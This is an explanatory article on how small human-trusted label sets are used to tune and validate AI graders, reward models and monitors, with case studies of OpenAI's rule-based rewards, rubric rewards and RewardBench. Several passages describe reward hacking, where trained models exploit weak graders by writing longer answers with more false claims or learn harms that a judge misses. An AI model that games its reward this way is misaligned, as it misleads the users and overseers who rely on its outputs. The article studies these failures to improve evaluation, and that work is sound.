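# Small gold datasets in AI alignment: what rests on them and how their errors spread

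## What a gold set is and what it is used for

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of the work consists of judging text, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, whether it refused a harmless request, or whether an AI agent misled the person it was working for. Training and testing produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other AI models to make most of these decisions. They check those models against a small set of decisions that people trust, which researchers call a gold set.

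In a typical case, a developer wants a chatbot to stop giving dangerous advice. Three specialists read 300 of its replies and mark each one harmful or harmless. An engineer writes instructions for a second language model to do the same, compares its labels with the specialists', and revises the instructions until the two agree on nearly all 300 replies. The second model is then used without the specialists to score every reply the chatbot produces in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Over several training runs, that can come to millions of replies. If the specialists misjudged some kind of reply, or the 300 contained no example of it, the second model can score it wrongly each time it comes up in training.

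A gold label is a judgment on one item that people treat as correct and use to check other judgments. A gold set is a small collection of items with gold labels, which developers use to tune, validate or calibrate something much larger. The second model in the example is a judge, meaning a language model or classifier that scores another model's output. A judge is also called a grader when its scores are used in training. Developers train a reward model on many comparisons between replies to predict which reply people prefer, then use its predictions as scores in training. A monitor reads an AI system's outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misconduct.

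In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight language models using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. Each run had 300 steps, with eight replies to each of 32 prompts at every step, so Jev scored 76,800 replies per run. The setting that determines when Jev's verdict counts as confident came from only 100 labelled items.

### Four jobs

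Tuning a grader means changing its instructions or settings until its verdicts match the gold labels. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tuned a grader that rates the sources an AI system cites when it answers questions about the news. Two experts labelled about 230 sources under written standards, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers then ran the grader on those sources, found the standards on which its ratings matched the experts' labels least, changed the grader and ran it again. The standards stayed fixed, so nobody could improve the match by changing the labels to suit the grader. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tuned their graders on 518 labelled replies.

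Validating a judge or reward model means testing it on labels that played no part in its design. A good match on the tuning items is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the engineers kept adjusting it until it matched them. Goldfarb's team held back about 150 sources for validation.

On those held-back sources, Goldfarb and colleagues measured the judge by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a judge misses cases and when it flags the wrong ones. The judge scored 0.97 at spotting state-controlled outlets and 0.81 at sorting sources into six types. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where language models supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores, the three researchers rated 150 replies themselves to check the evaluation judge. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But it rated some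 kinds of reply as less harmful than they did, so they used it to track changes during training and not to measure absolute levels. Government guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to validate judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and to keep the items they tune on separate from the items they report results on.

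Many judges and monitors return a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be to set off an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. The best threshold t is the one that maximises R₁(t), the share of true cases that set off the alarm, while keeping R₀(t), the share of harmless cases that set it off, no higher than a chosen acceptable limit α. Estimating the two shares requires labelled cases of both kinds, and several task suites in AgentDojo, a test bed for AI agents, have too few to calibrate a separate threshold for each.

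Even when there are enough labels to set a threshold, very few of them can determine its value. Lee and colleagues defined Jev's confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability it returns. They then chose the lowest cut-off at which verdicts with at least that confidence were at least 95% accurate on the 100 items, which was 0.93. For the next version of Jev, the same rule would have given 0.86, and one or two items accounted for the whole difference. They kept 0.93, which still met the 95% requirement.

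A gold set can also serve as a canary test, a small fixed test that a team reruns on every new model version to catch changes early. When Jev changed version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their offline test items, a large set by the standards of the field, for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items in each dataset. Reruns need the same items each time, but new items are also needed as the world changes. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test prompts fixed and refresh the rest. They do not publish the prompts, because AI companies could then optimise for them.

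### Gold is a role

A label is called "gold" because of how people use it, so it may be wrong, and a person may not have written it. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) reserves "golden" for human-annotated data and calls synthetic data "silver", but others use the term more loosely. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several ways to build a gold set, including having a strong model draft the labels and people verify them. Verification can change many of the labels. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), two researchers reviewed 300 labels proposed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed 114.

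Sometimes a model makes the final decision on the reference labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) had GPT-5.4 produce labels from the verdicts of several strong models, to test their method for finding wrong answers in benchmarks. They call these reference labels "weak", which is fair. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that expert consensus is not objective truth either, and leave open whether an equally qualified panel would have set different targets.

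### Wrong labels, and right labels that mislead

A plain labelling error is a label that was already wrong when it was written. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an automated check of about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which models tended to reject the published answer. The check confirmed 238 wrong gold labels. The error rate across whole benchmarks is probably much lower, because the check covered only suspicious questions.

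Even if every label in a gold set is correct, the set can fail through contamination, which occurs when its items or answers have reached the model or judge under test. Suppose a team posts its 200 labelled replies online, and a year later a new judge matches 198 of them because its training data included the page. The judge's score then measures memory. Wrong labels can help expose contamination. Land and Bikel found that one reward model agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as mistaken, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark would explain this.

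A gold set is stale when its labels or items no longer fit current models, policies or uses. Suppose a company once told its chatbot to refuse all questions about medicine doses, and now wants it to answer them. The old labels are correct under the old policy, but a grader tuned to them will penalise the answers the company now wants.

A gold set is unrepresentative when its items differ systematically from the cases where people will rely on the result. A judge might do well on 300 short English replies and then be used to grade long coding sessions in Korean, where the 300 labels are little evidence of how well it will do. A common cause is choosing items for convenience. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12% drew their items only from readily accessible datasets and another 27% did so in part.

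Relabelling fixes labelling errors, and it can fix a stale set if the items still resemble current use. If the set has leaked or was badly sampled, relabelling doesn't help, and the set needs different items.

### What a hundred labels can show

Even if a gold set is clean, current and representative, scores measured on it are subject to sampling error. Suppose a judge agrees with 90 of 100 gold labels on items drawn at random. The standard error of that share is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 6 percentage points. The judge's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 84% to 96%, which is an error rate between about one reply in six and one in 25.

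*R³* (2026), a paper on training robots to reason in words, reports this result for the judge behind its training reward, which agreed with the majority of three people on 90 of 100 items. Two alternative judges reached 91 and 93. A gap of three items in 100 could easily be chance, so the check cannot show which judge is best. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 997 replies, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. That is about a third of the margin for 100 items, but it took about ten times the labels because the margin shrinks only with the square root of their number.

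The simple formula works poorly for very small sets and for scores near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is a better method. In the cybersecurity audit, two people checked 50 of the automated verifier's decisions and confirmed 46, or 92%. The Wilson interval for that result is 81.2% to 96.8%, which extends further below 92% than above it.

When there are no failures, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. We can instead ask how high the failure rate could be and still leave a fair chance of seeing none. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 768 failures over the 76,800 replies in one of Lee and colleagues' training runs.

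Splitting a small gold set into categories makes its estimates even less reliable. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) had 200 human-checked replies, which was enough for an overall figure but generally too few to estimate each category of harm reliably.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Overall accuracy also conceals which way a judge errs. Suppose that 10 of the 100 replies are harmful and the verdicts fall as follows.

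| | Gold label: harmful | Gold label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the reply | 4 (caught) | 4 (false alarms) |
| Judge passes the reply | 6 (missed) | 86 (correctly passed) |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, 4 of 10, or 40%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes, 86 of 90, or about 96%. Accuracy is 90%, but a judge that passed every reply would also score 90%. Sensitivity is calculated from only the 10 true cases, so its 95% range runs from about 17% to 69%. Work on monitors often reports these measures as error rates. For example, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses false alarm risk, which is one minus specificity, and missed detection risk, which is one minus sensitivity.

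The pattern in the table occurs in practice. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers of a grammar benchmark, where each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one. Models that chose the better sentence agreed with most labels but caught fewer of the bad pairs than a single person did. Models that rated the sentences caught more, but also flagged many good pairs.

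Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies but did not confidently flag any harmless ones. When a judge supplies rewards, such one-sided errors matter more than one would expect from their number, because the model in training can learn to produce the kind of harm the judge misses.

### No census

Nobody has counted the gold sets in alignment, or recorded how large they are, who labelled them and what depends on them. The nearest counts come from neighbouring fields. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found 679 papers on text generation that used a language model as a judge, and 254 of them explicitly compared the model's judgments with human ones. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a median of two human evaluators per study.

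*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that researchers do not typically justify the number of labels they use to validate a judge. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and estimated that between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty. We can therefore judge how much of alignment depends on small gold sets only from individual cases where developers have disclosed enough to trace what they built on the labels.

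## OpenAI's rule-based rewards and their 518 labelled replies

In 2024 OpenAI described in unusual detail rule-based rewards, a method for training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, and released the small gold dataset behind it, 518 labelled replies. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

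### From a written policy to a reward

The method starts from two documents. A content policy sorts users' requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for people who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the person feels and encourages them to seek help. The third type, compliance, is for harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous. For their experiments, Mu and colleagues used a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

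Mu's team broke the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Rules then rank replies by which propositions are true of them. If a request calls for a hard refusal, a reply that apologises and declines is ideal, one that also lectures the user is worse, and one that supplies the dangerous information is worst. The team chose narrow propositions because language models were more accurate at judging these than at rating a reply against a whole policy.

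A language model serves as the grader. For each proposition it receives the conversation, a description of the policy and some worked examples, and it answers yes or no. The method uses the probability of a "yes", not the answer itself. These probabilities are the features φᵢ, along with five more that combine them, such as the probability that the reply is ideal. The total reward for a reply is

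R_tot = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_rm is the score from a reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, and wᵢ is the weight on feature i.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the chatbot declines but calls the request reprehensible. The helpfulness score for this reply is nearly the same as for a polite refusal. But the grader gives "uses judgmental language" a high probability, and the negative weight on that feature lowers the total score. Over many such replies, reinforcement learning makes the chatbot lecture less.

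The weights come from synthetic data. Mu's team had a language model write four replies of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then chose the weights that minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse reply) − R_tot(better reply))

over pairs of replies to the same prompt. A pair adds nothing to this average once the better reply scores at least one point higher. Each response type has only 18 to 23 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per type were enough.

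### What depends on the labels

The researchers built the gold set to tune the grader's prompts. A language model wrote conversations to cover the policy's categories and propositions, and the researchers marked which propositions were true of the last reply in each. The requests call for compliance in 268 of the 518 cases, a hard refusal in 132 and a soft refusal in 118. The researchers tuned a separate prompt for each proposition, usually over several rounds.

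| Part of the method | Where it comes from | Link to the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prompts | Hand-tuning on the gold set | Direct |
| Cut-offs that turn probabilities into yes or no in the automated evaluation | Optimisation on the gold set | Direct |
| Rule-based part of the reward | The grader's probabilities | Through the prompts |
| Synthetic replies | A language model writes them, and the graders help filter them | Through the prompts |
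| Weights wᵢ | Synthetic comparisons | Only through the filter and the features |
| Helpfulness reward model | Separate human comparisons | None |
| Training prompts | An automated moderation model | None |
| Human evaluation of the finished chatbot | Researchers' own judgments | None |

Grading errors can enter training a second way, through the filter. A grader that overlooks judgmental language will score lecturing refusals too highly, and it can also let them into the synthetic data as examples of ideal replies. The chatbot learns to imitate these examples before reinforcement learning begins.

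### How well the grader and the chatbot did

Mean accuracy across the 21 propositions was 43.8% for the smallest grader, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two sizes, and 93.6% for the largest, a model about the size of GPT-4. The main experiments used the largest grader. Its accuracy on individual propositions, listed in an appendix, ranged from 82.9% for "fully complies" to 99.6% for "uses threatening language". It was 96.9% accurate on whether a reply contains disallowed content, the most important question for safety.

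Some of these figures overstate the grader's ability. On threatening language, the smallest model scored 2.9% and the next size up scored 97.6%. Most likely, very few of the replies contain threats, and the smallest model answered "yes" almost every time while the larger one answered "no". A grader could therefore score above 97% without detecting any threats, and the appendix doesn't report sensitivity.

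The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards reached an F1 of 97.1, against 91.7 for a version trained on human safety ratings. F1 here combines the share of replies free of disallowed content with the share of harmless requests that the chatbot does not refuse. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The version trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of harmless requests. The version trained with rule-based rewards refused 3% and produced disallowed content in just under 3% of cases.

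A third version, with no safety training at all, scored 95.8. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8 points, so this test doesn't show a clear difference between it and the rule-based version. Better evidence of a safety gain comes from 790 unsafe prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from outside OpenAI, judged the replies without using the gold set. It passed 95.2% of the rule-based version's replies and 85.7% of those from the version without safety training.

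Mu and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on the same number of labels, using 518 human-rated replies. In a mid-sized chatbot, this gave an F1 of 81.5, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards. Different people supplied the two sets of labels, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

### Tuning and scoring on the same labels

OpenAI states in its notes to the released data, *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), that it used the gold set both to tune prompts and to calculate the grader's accuracy, so the 93.6% is not a held-out score. The paper's appendix divides the set into 351 "train" and 167 "test" conversations, but the published scores can't come from the 167 alone. The score for the threatening-language proposition is 99.6%, and one mistake in 167 would give 99.4%. A score of 99.6% is 249 out of 250, and the gold set contains exactly 250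 replies of the two refusal types, the only types for which the method uses this proposition.

This weakens one of the paper's safeguards. The automated evaluation reuses the graders from training, so the same mistakes could affect both. Mu and colleagues cite the graders' high accuracy on the gold set as reassurance.

When an engineer picks the prompt that scores highest on a set of tuning items, that score tends to overstate the prompt's accuracy. Suppose the engineer tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%. On 100 items, each score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 92%, even though that prompt is no better than the rest. On 518 items, the standard error is 1.6 points and the best score will average about 88%. *A Methodological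 Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* points out that this happens even though the language model never changes.

Real prompts are often variants of one another and fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves, and the best prompt appears about 88% accurate on 100 items. But Mu's team rewrote each prompt to fix particular mistakes in the gold set, which can fit it to those items more closely than choosing the best of several finished prompts would. The true accuracy is probably a few points below 93.6%. The largest grader would still be far ahead of the next size, but the overestimate matters more for propositions that concern only the 118 soft refusals, where the standard error is about twice as large.

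*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges that check AI-written clinical notes, has since measured the effect directly. The researchers searched for better judge prompts using 20 doctor–patient consultations. Two of the searches produced gains of five to seven points, which vanished on 47 consultations that the search had not used. In one case the apparent winner was ahead on eight consultations and behind on three, a result that chance could easily produce. The researchers then saved a new prompt only if it beat the old one on held-out data.

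Automatic optimisers have the same problem with prompts for other tasks. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one optimiser tried 20 edits to a question-answering system's instructions and accepted one that raised F1 from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection items, but F1 fell by 3.2 points on held-out questions. A different optimiser kept most of its gain on mathematics problems, improving by 6 points on 100 selection items and by 4.4 points on the test set.

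### When the policy changes

OpenAI's main argument for using few labels is speed. Human ratings of whole replies reflect the policy in force at the time, so developers may have to discard them when the policy changes. Lilian Weng, who co-authored the rule-based rewards paper and headed safety systems at OpenAI at the time, told VentureBeat that teams discuss the nuances of a policy for so long that "by the end, the policy may have already evolved". With rule-based rewards, developers can edit a rule and refit the weights in minutes.

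Mistakes are also easier to fix. In the first version of the human-ratings baseline, only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal. The resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation, and the team discovered this only after reinforcement learning had finished.

A new policy can also make gold labels out of date, depending on the proposition they record. Whether a reply "contains a short apology" is the same under any policy, so if developers stop wanting apologies, they can change the rule and keep the labels. But labels for "contains disallowed content" may need to change, because the policy defines what is disallowed.

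OpenAI has since made both kinds of change. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced the choice between refusing and complying with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Refusals should now offer constructive alternatives, whereas the 2024 rules counted anything beyond a brief refusal as a fault. Changing the rules could handle that. But the policy on wrongdoing also changed. It used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice, and now depends on whether the reply would meaningfully help someone do harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work has become acceptable. Under the new policy, people would have to relabel "disallowed content" across the gold set and add replies of the new, partly helpful kind.

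Relabelling 518 replies is still far less work than collecting tens of thousands of new ratings, so OpenAI's argument largely holds. But developers may not notice that the labels are out of date, because the accuracy of a grader tuned to them will stay high on the gold set after the policy changes.

### Rubric rewards since 2025

More recent work extends the idea from one list of propositions to a separate list for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to grade the replies. In one version of the method, GPT-4o-mini marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets.

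Researchers check these graders in different ways. Gunjal's team tested whether judges scored approved medical answers above deliberately damaged copies, using about 3,000 prompts. This shows that a judge can rank two replies, but not that it marks each criterion correctly. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a more direct test of this, comparing graders with experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a reply and a criterion. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), developers trained the grader on a "golden set" of expert evaluations and kept other human labels for testing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller check, by two authors, of a reference judge at 24 sampled points in training. The average error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

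*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubric rewards to the safety of AI agents and compares model-written rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. This comparison checks the criteria, but a grader could still misapply good ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that work on rubric rewards usually treats the grader as a "fixed implementation detail", although the choice of grader changes the trained model.

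In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of grader can matter. They trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Against about 3,200 expert labels on medical replies, the graders scored only four points apart, at 76.3 and 80.2, on a version of F1 that averages over met and unmet criteria. During training, the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

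A fixed gold set can miss this because it may contain few of the replies that the model learns to exploit, such as those that meet only half of a two-part criterion. The expert labels in this study covered replies by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to different prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the check therefore shows general competence at grading, not accuracy on the replies in their training runs.

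A judge's accuracy can also drop sharply from one kind of task to another. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human labels on whether research reports and records of coding agents met particular criteria. They scored judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best scores were 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding, both close to human level, but one smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fell from 89.3% on reports to 70.8% on coding. They advise validating a judge in the setting where it will be used. This is laborious, since their labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, and the two groups of people who labelled every item still disagreed on nearly 10% of them.

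An accurate grader can't make up for a poor rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, three judge models given the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and the trained model had learned to write longer answers with more false claims. Gold labels on individual criteria would not have revealed the problem, because the grader could mark every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer.

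## RewardBench and the validation of reward models

Rubric rewards depend on someone writing down what a good reply contains. A reward model instead learns this from comparisons in which a person or another model has chosen one reply over another. Developers can use its scores to guide reinforcement learning, and also to pick the best of several drafts or filter training data.

Developers check reward models on fixed sets of comparisons. The standard sets are RewardBench (2024) and its successor, RewardBench 2 (2025). Language models and mechanical rules supplied many of the labels in both.

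### From comparisons to scores

The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, the predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. If two replies score 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred, and it gives the same figure for scores of 102 and 101. Training minimises the average of

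log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

over all the pairs. This loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores 2 and the rejected one 1, and 1.31 if the scores are the other way round. A wrong label therefore pushes the reward model to reverse a ranking it had right.

A reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit, so nobody can check a score of 7 on its own, but people can check whether the better of two replies scores higher. The most direct test of a reward model is to train a chatbot with it and see how good the chatbot becomes, but this takes a full training run. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark as a substitute that takes less computation. The substitute works only if benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be in practice.

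### How RewardBench got its labels

Nathan Lambert and colleagues built the original RewardBench from pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. The pairs cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the labels came from rules, as Land and Bikel describe in their audit. Some of the chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that publishes each model's win rate but doesn't mark a preferred reply for each prompt. Lambert's team took two models with very different win rates, labelled the stronger model's reply as chosen, and checked the rankings by hand.

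A stronger model can still give the worse reply. For example, one prompt asks the chatbot to play a climber on the summit of Everest and describe its emotions. The chosen reply begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one plays the part. A reward model that prefers the rejected reply is marked wrong.

Other labeling rules also produced errors. Some of the harder chat labels came from GPT-4, which had scored the chosen reply 7 or 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 5 or 6. In one such pair, about business etiquette in Japan, the chosen reply claims that women take the lead in meetings, the reverse of the usual norm. The coding labels relied on unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output. The tests for one function did not catch that it rounds down when the prompt asks for the nearest whole number. In one safety item, the user asks for help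 with a legal notice about a shared fence, and the chosen reply is a refusal.

By mid-2025 the best open reward models scored about 95% on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) found that gains from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks, and that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### What changed in RewardBench 2

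RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% come from real chatbot users and were previously unpublished, so models are less likely to have seen them. In five domains, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. In the sixth domain, Ties, several answers are correct. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

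| Domain | Prompts | What decides which reply is correct | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The prompts |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program that tests the instruction | Whether the instruction suits the prompt |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote of model answers | Every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o, using written rubrics | About half the items |
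| Focus | 495 | How the team produced the replies | The method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers, with AI help | Every item |

People therefore checked individual labels for about 510 prompts, and a program determined the labels for another 160. The other 64% of the labels depend on language models or on how Malik and colleagues produced the replies. For Focus, a language model altered each prompt slightly, and replies to the altered prompt served as wrong answers to the original. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted replies into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude picked the most accurate reply in each set of four. The team discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. This removes errors that only one model makes but leaves those that both make.

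The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties item carries nearly five times the weight of one Focus item. This uneven weighting also makes the average less certain. If we treat every domain score as a simple share of correct answers, the 95% margin of error on the leading model's average of 77.2 is about 2 points. The fifth-placed model scored 76.1, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance.

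### Does a high score predict good results?

Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first was best-of-16 selection, in which a chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the reply it scored highest. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to pick better replies, with a correlation of 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain were the best predictor of performance on this test. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation could be high even if RewardBench 2 is poor at separating the best ones.

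The evidence that benchmark scores predict results in reinforcement learning is weaker. The team trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1. A version trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model reached 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the chatbot to about 60.3 as well.

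Some top-scoring reward models did much worse when they came from a different lineage than the policy, the model being trained. The policy was Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had developed from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Reward models built on Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve it, even though both descend from the same base model. Results also fell when a reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those in the training run. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

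One reason for the gap is that a benchmark checks only the order of scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. A reward model that ranks every reply correctly but gives them all nearly the same score provides little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite earlier research that found that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores affect training.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as the better reply. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between replies, and a separate set of replies with checkable answers. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that, in Liu and colleagues' comparison, scores on the human votes had a correlation of only 0.03 with RewardBench 2 scores. Some difference makes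 sense because people's votes reflect taste as well as correctness. A reward model that leads one benchmark may still be mediocre on another, so developers have to decide which kind of judgment they need.

### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

In May 2026 Land and Bikel audited both versions of RewardBench and five other benchmarks, with 20,986 items in all. They gave the items to 114 models and looked for labels that the better models tended to reject. This method needs no new gold labels. Sander Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2.

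Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It describes the chance that a model with ability θ gives the answer marked correct on an item:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is b, and a sets how steeply the curve changes with ability. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model gives the marked answer, perhaps by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that a very strong model does so. It should be close to 1 on a sound item. If the marked answer is wrong, strong models will give a different answer and the ceiling will be low.

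Estimating d directly gave unstable results, so Land and Bikel used a forced-ceiling test:

1. They removed 1,822 items that couldn't help, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer.
2. They estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better.
3. They fitted two curves to each of the 19,164 remaining items, keeping the abilities fixed. One curve had a ceiling of 1, so it had to rise with ability. The other had a ceiling of 0, so it had to fall.
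4. They subtracted the fit of the rising curve from the fit of the falling one, measuring fit by the average log-likelihood of the models' answers. A positive result flags the item.

Suppose the weaker half of the models choose the marked answer 50% of the time and the stronger half only 10%. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.61. A falling curve can match both groups, with an average of about −0.51. The difference is +0.10, so the test flags the item.

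The test flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled according to GPT-5.4's reference labels, which could share the biases of the models under study. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all strong models share. Land and Bikel also reviewed more than 500 of the highest-scoring items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes endorsed a label when either reply was defensible.

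Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200, or seven fewer correct flags than the forced-ceiling test. This suggests that most of the signal is disagreement among strong models. The forced-ceiling test has a larger advantage further down the list, but it needs a large panel of models. With only 15, its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to about 85%.

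Precision also doesn't measure how many errors the test misses. About 81% of all the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there are over 18,000 unflagged items, so the test missed roughly 550 bad items and found about 700, a little over half of the total. It can also flag correct labels when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. This seems to explain why it flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions whose labels Land and Bikel assumed were correct.

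### Where the wrong labels came from

The most common cause was a mechanical rule for making labels. RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score style above substance, pairs a short correct reply with a long flawed one. Sometimes the short reply is too short to be useful. For a prompt asking how to make escargot, the chosen reply is a one-sentence summary and the rejected one is a full recipe. The test flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hardest chat subset. In RewardBench 2, the labels for precise instruction following come from programs that can check whether a reply contains a required word but not whether the reply is good. The test flagged 23 of the 112 items there, the highest share in that benchmark.

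Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one primary-school maths problem, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer marked correct is 150, but the right answer, 240, isn't among the options. The mistake was in GSM8K, the original set of problems, and remained in a later multiple-choice version. In another case, researchers introduced a wrong answer to a physics question when they turned it into a multiple-choice item, and the error carried over to a third benchmark.

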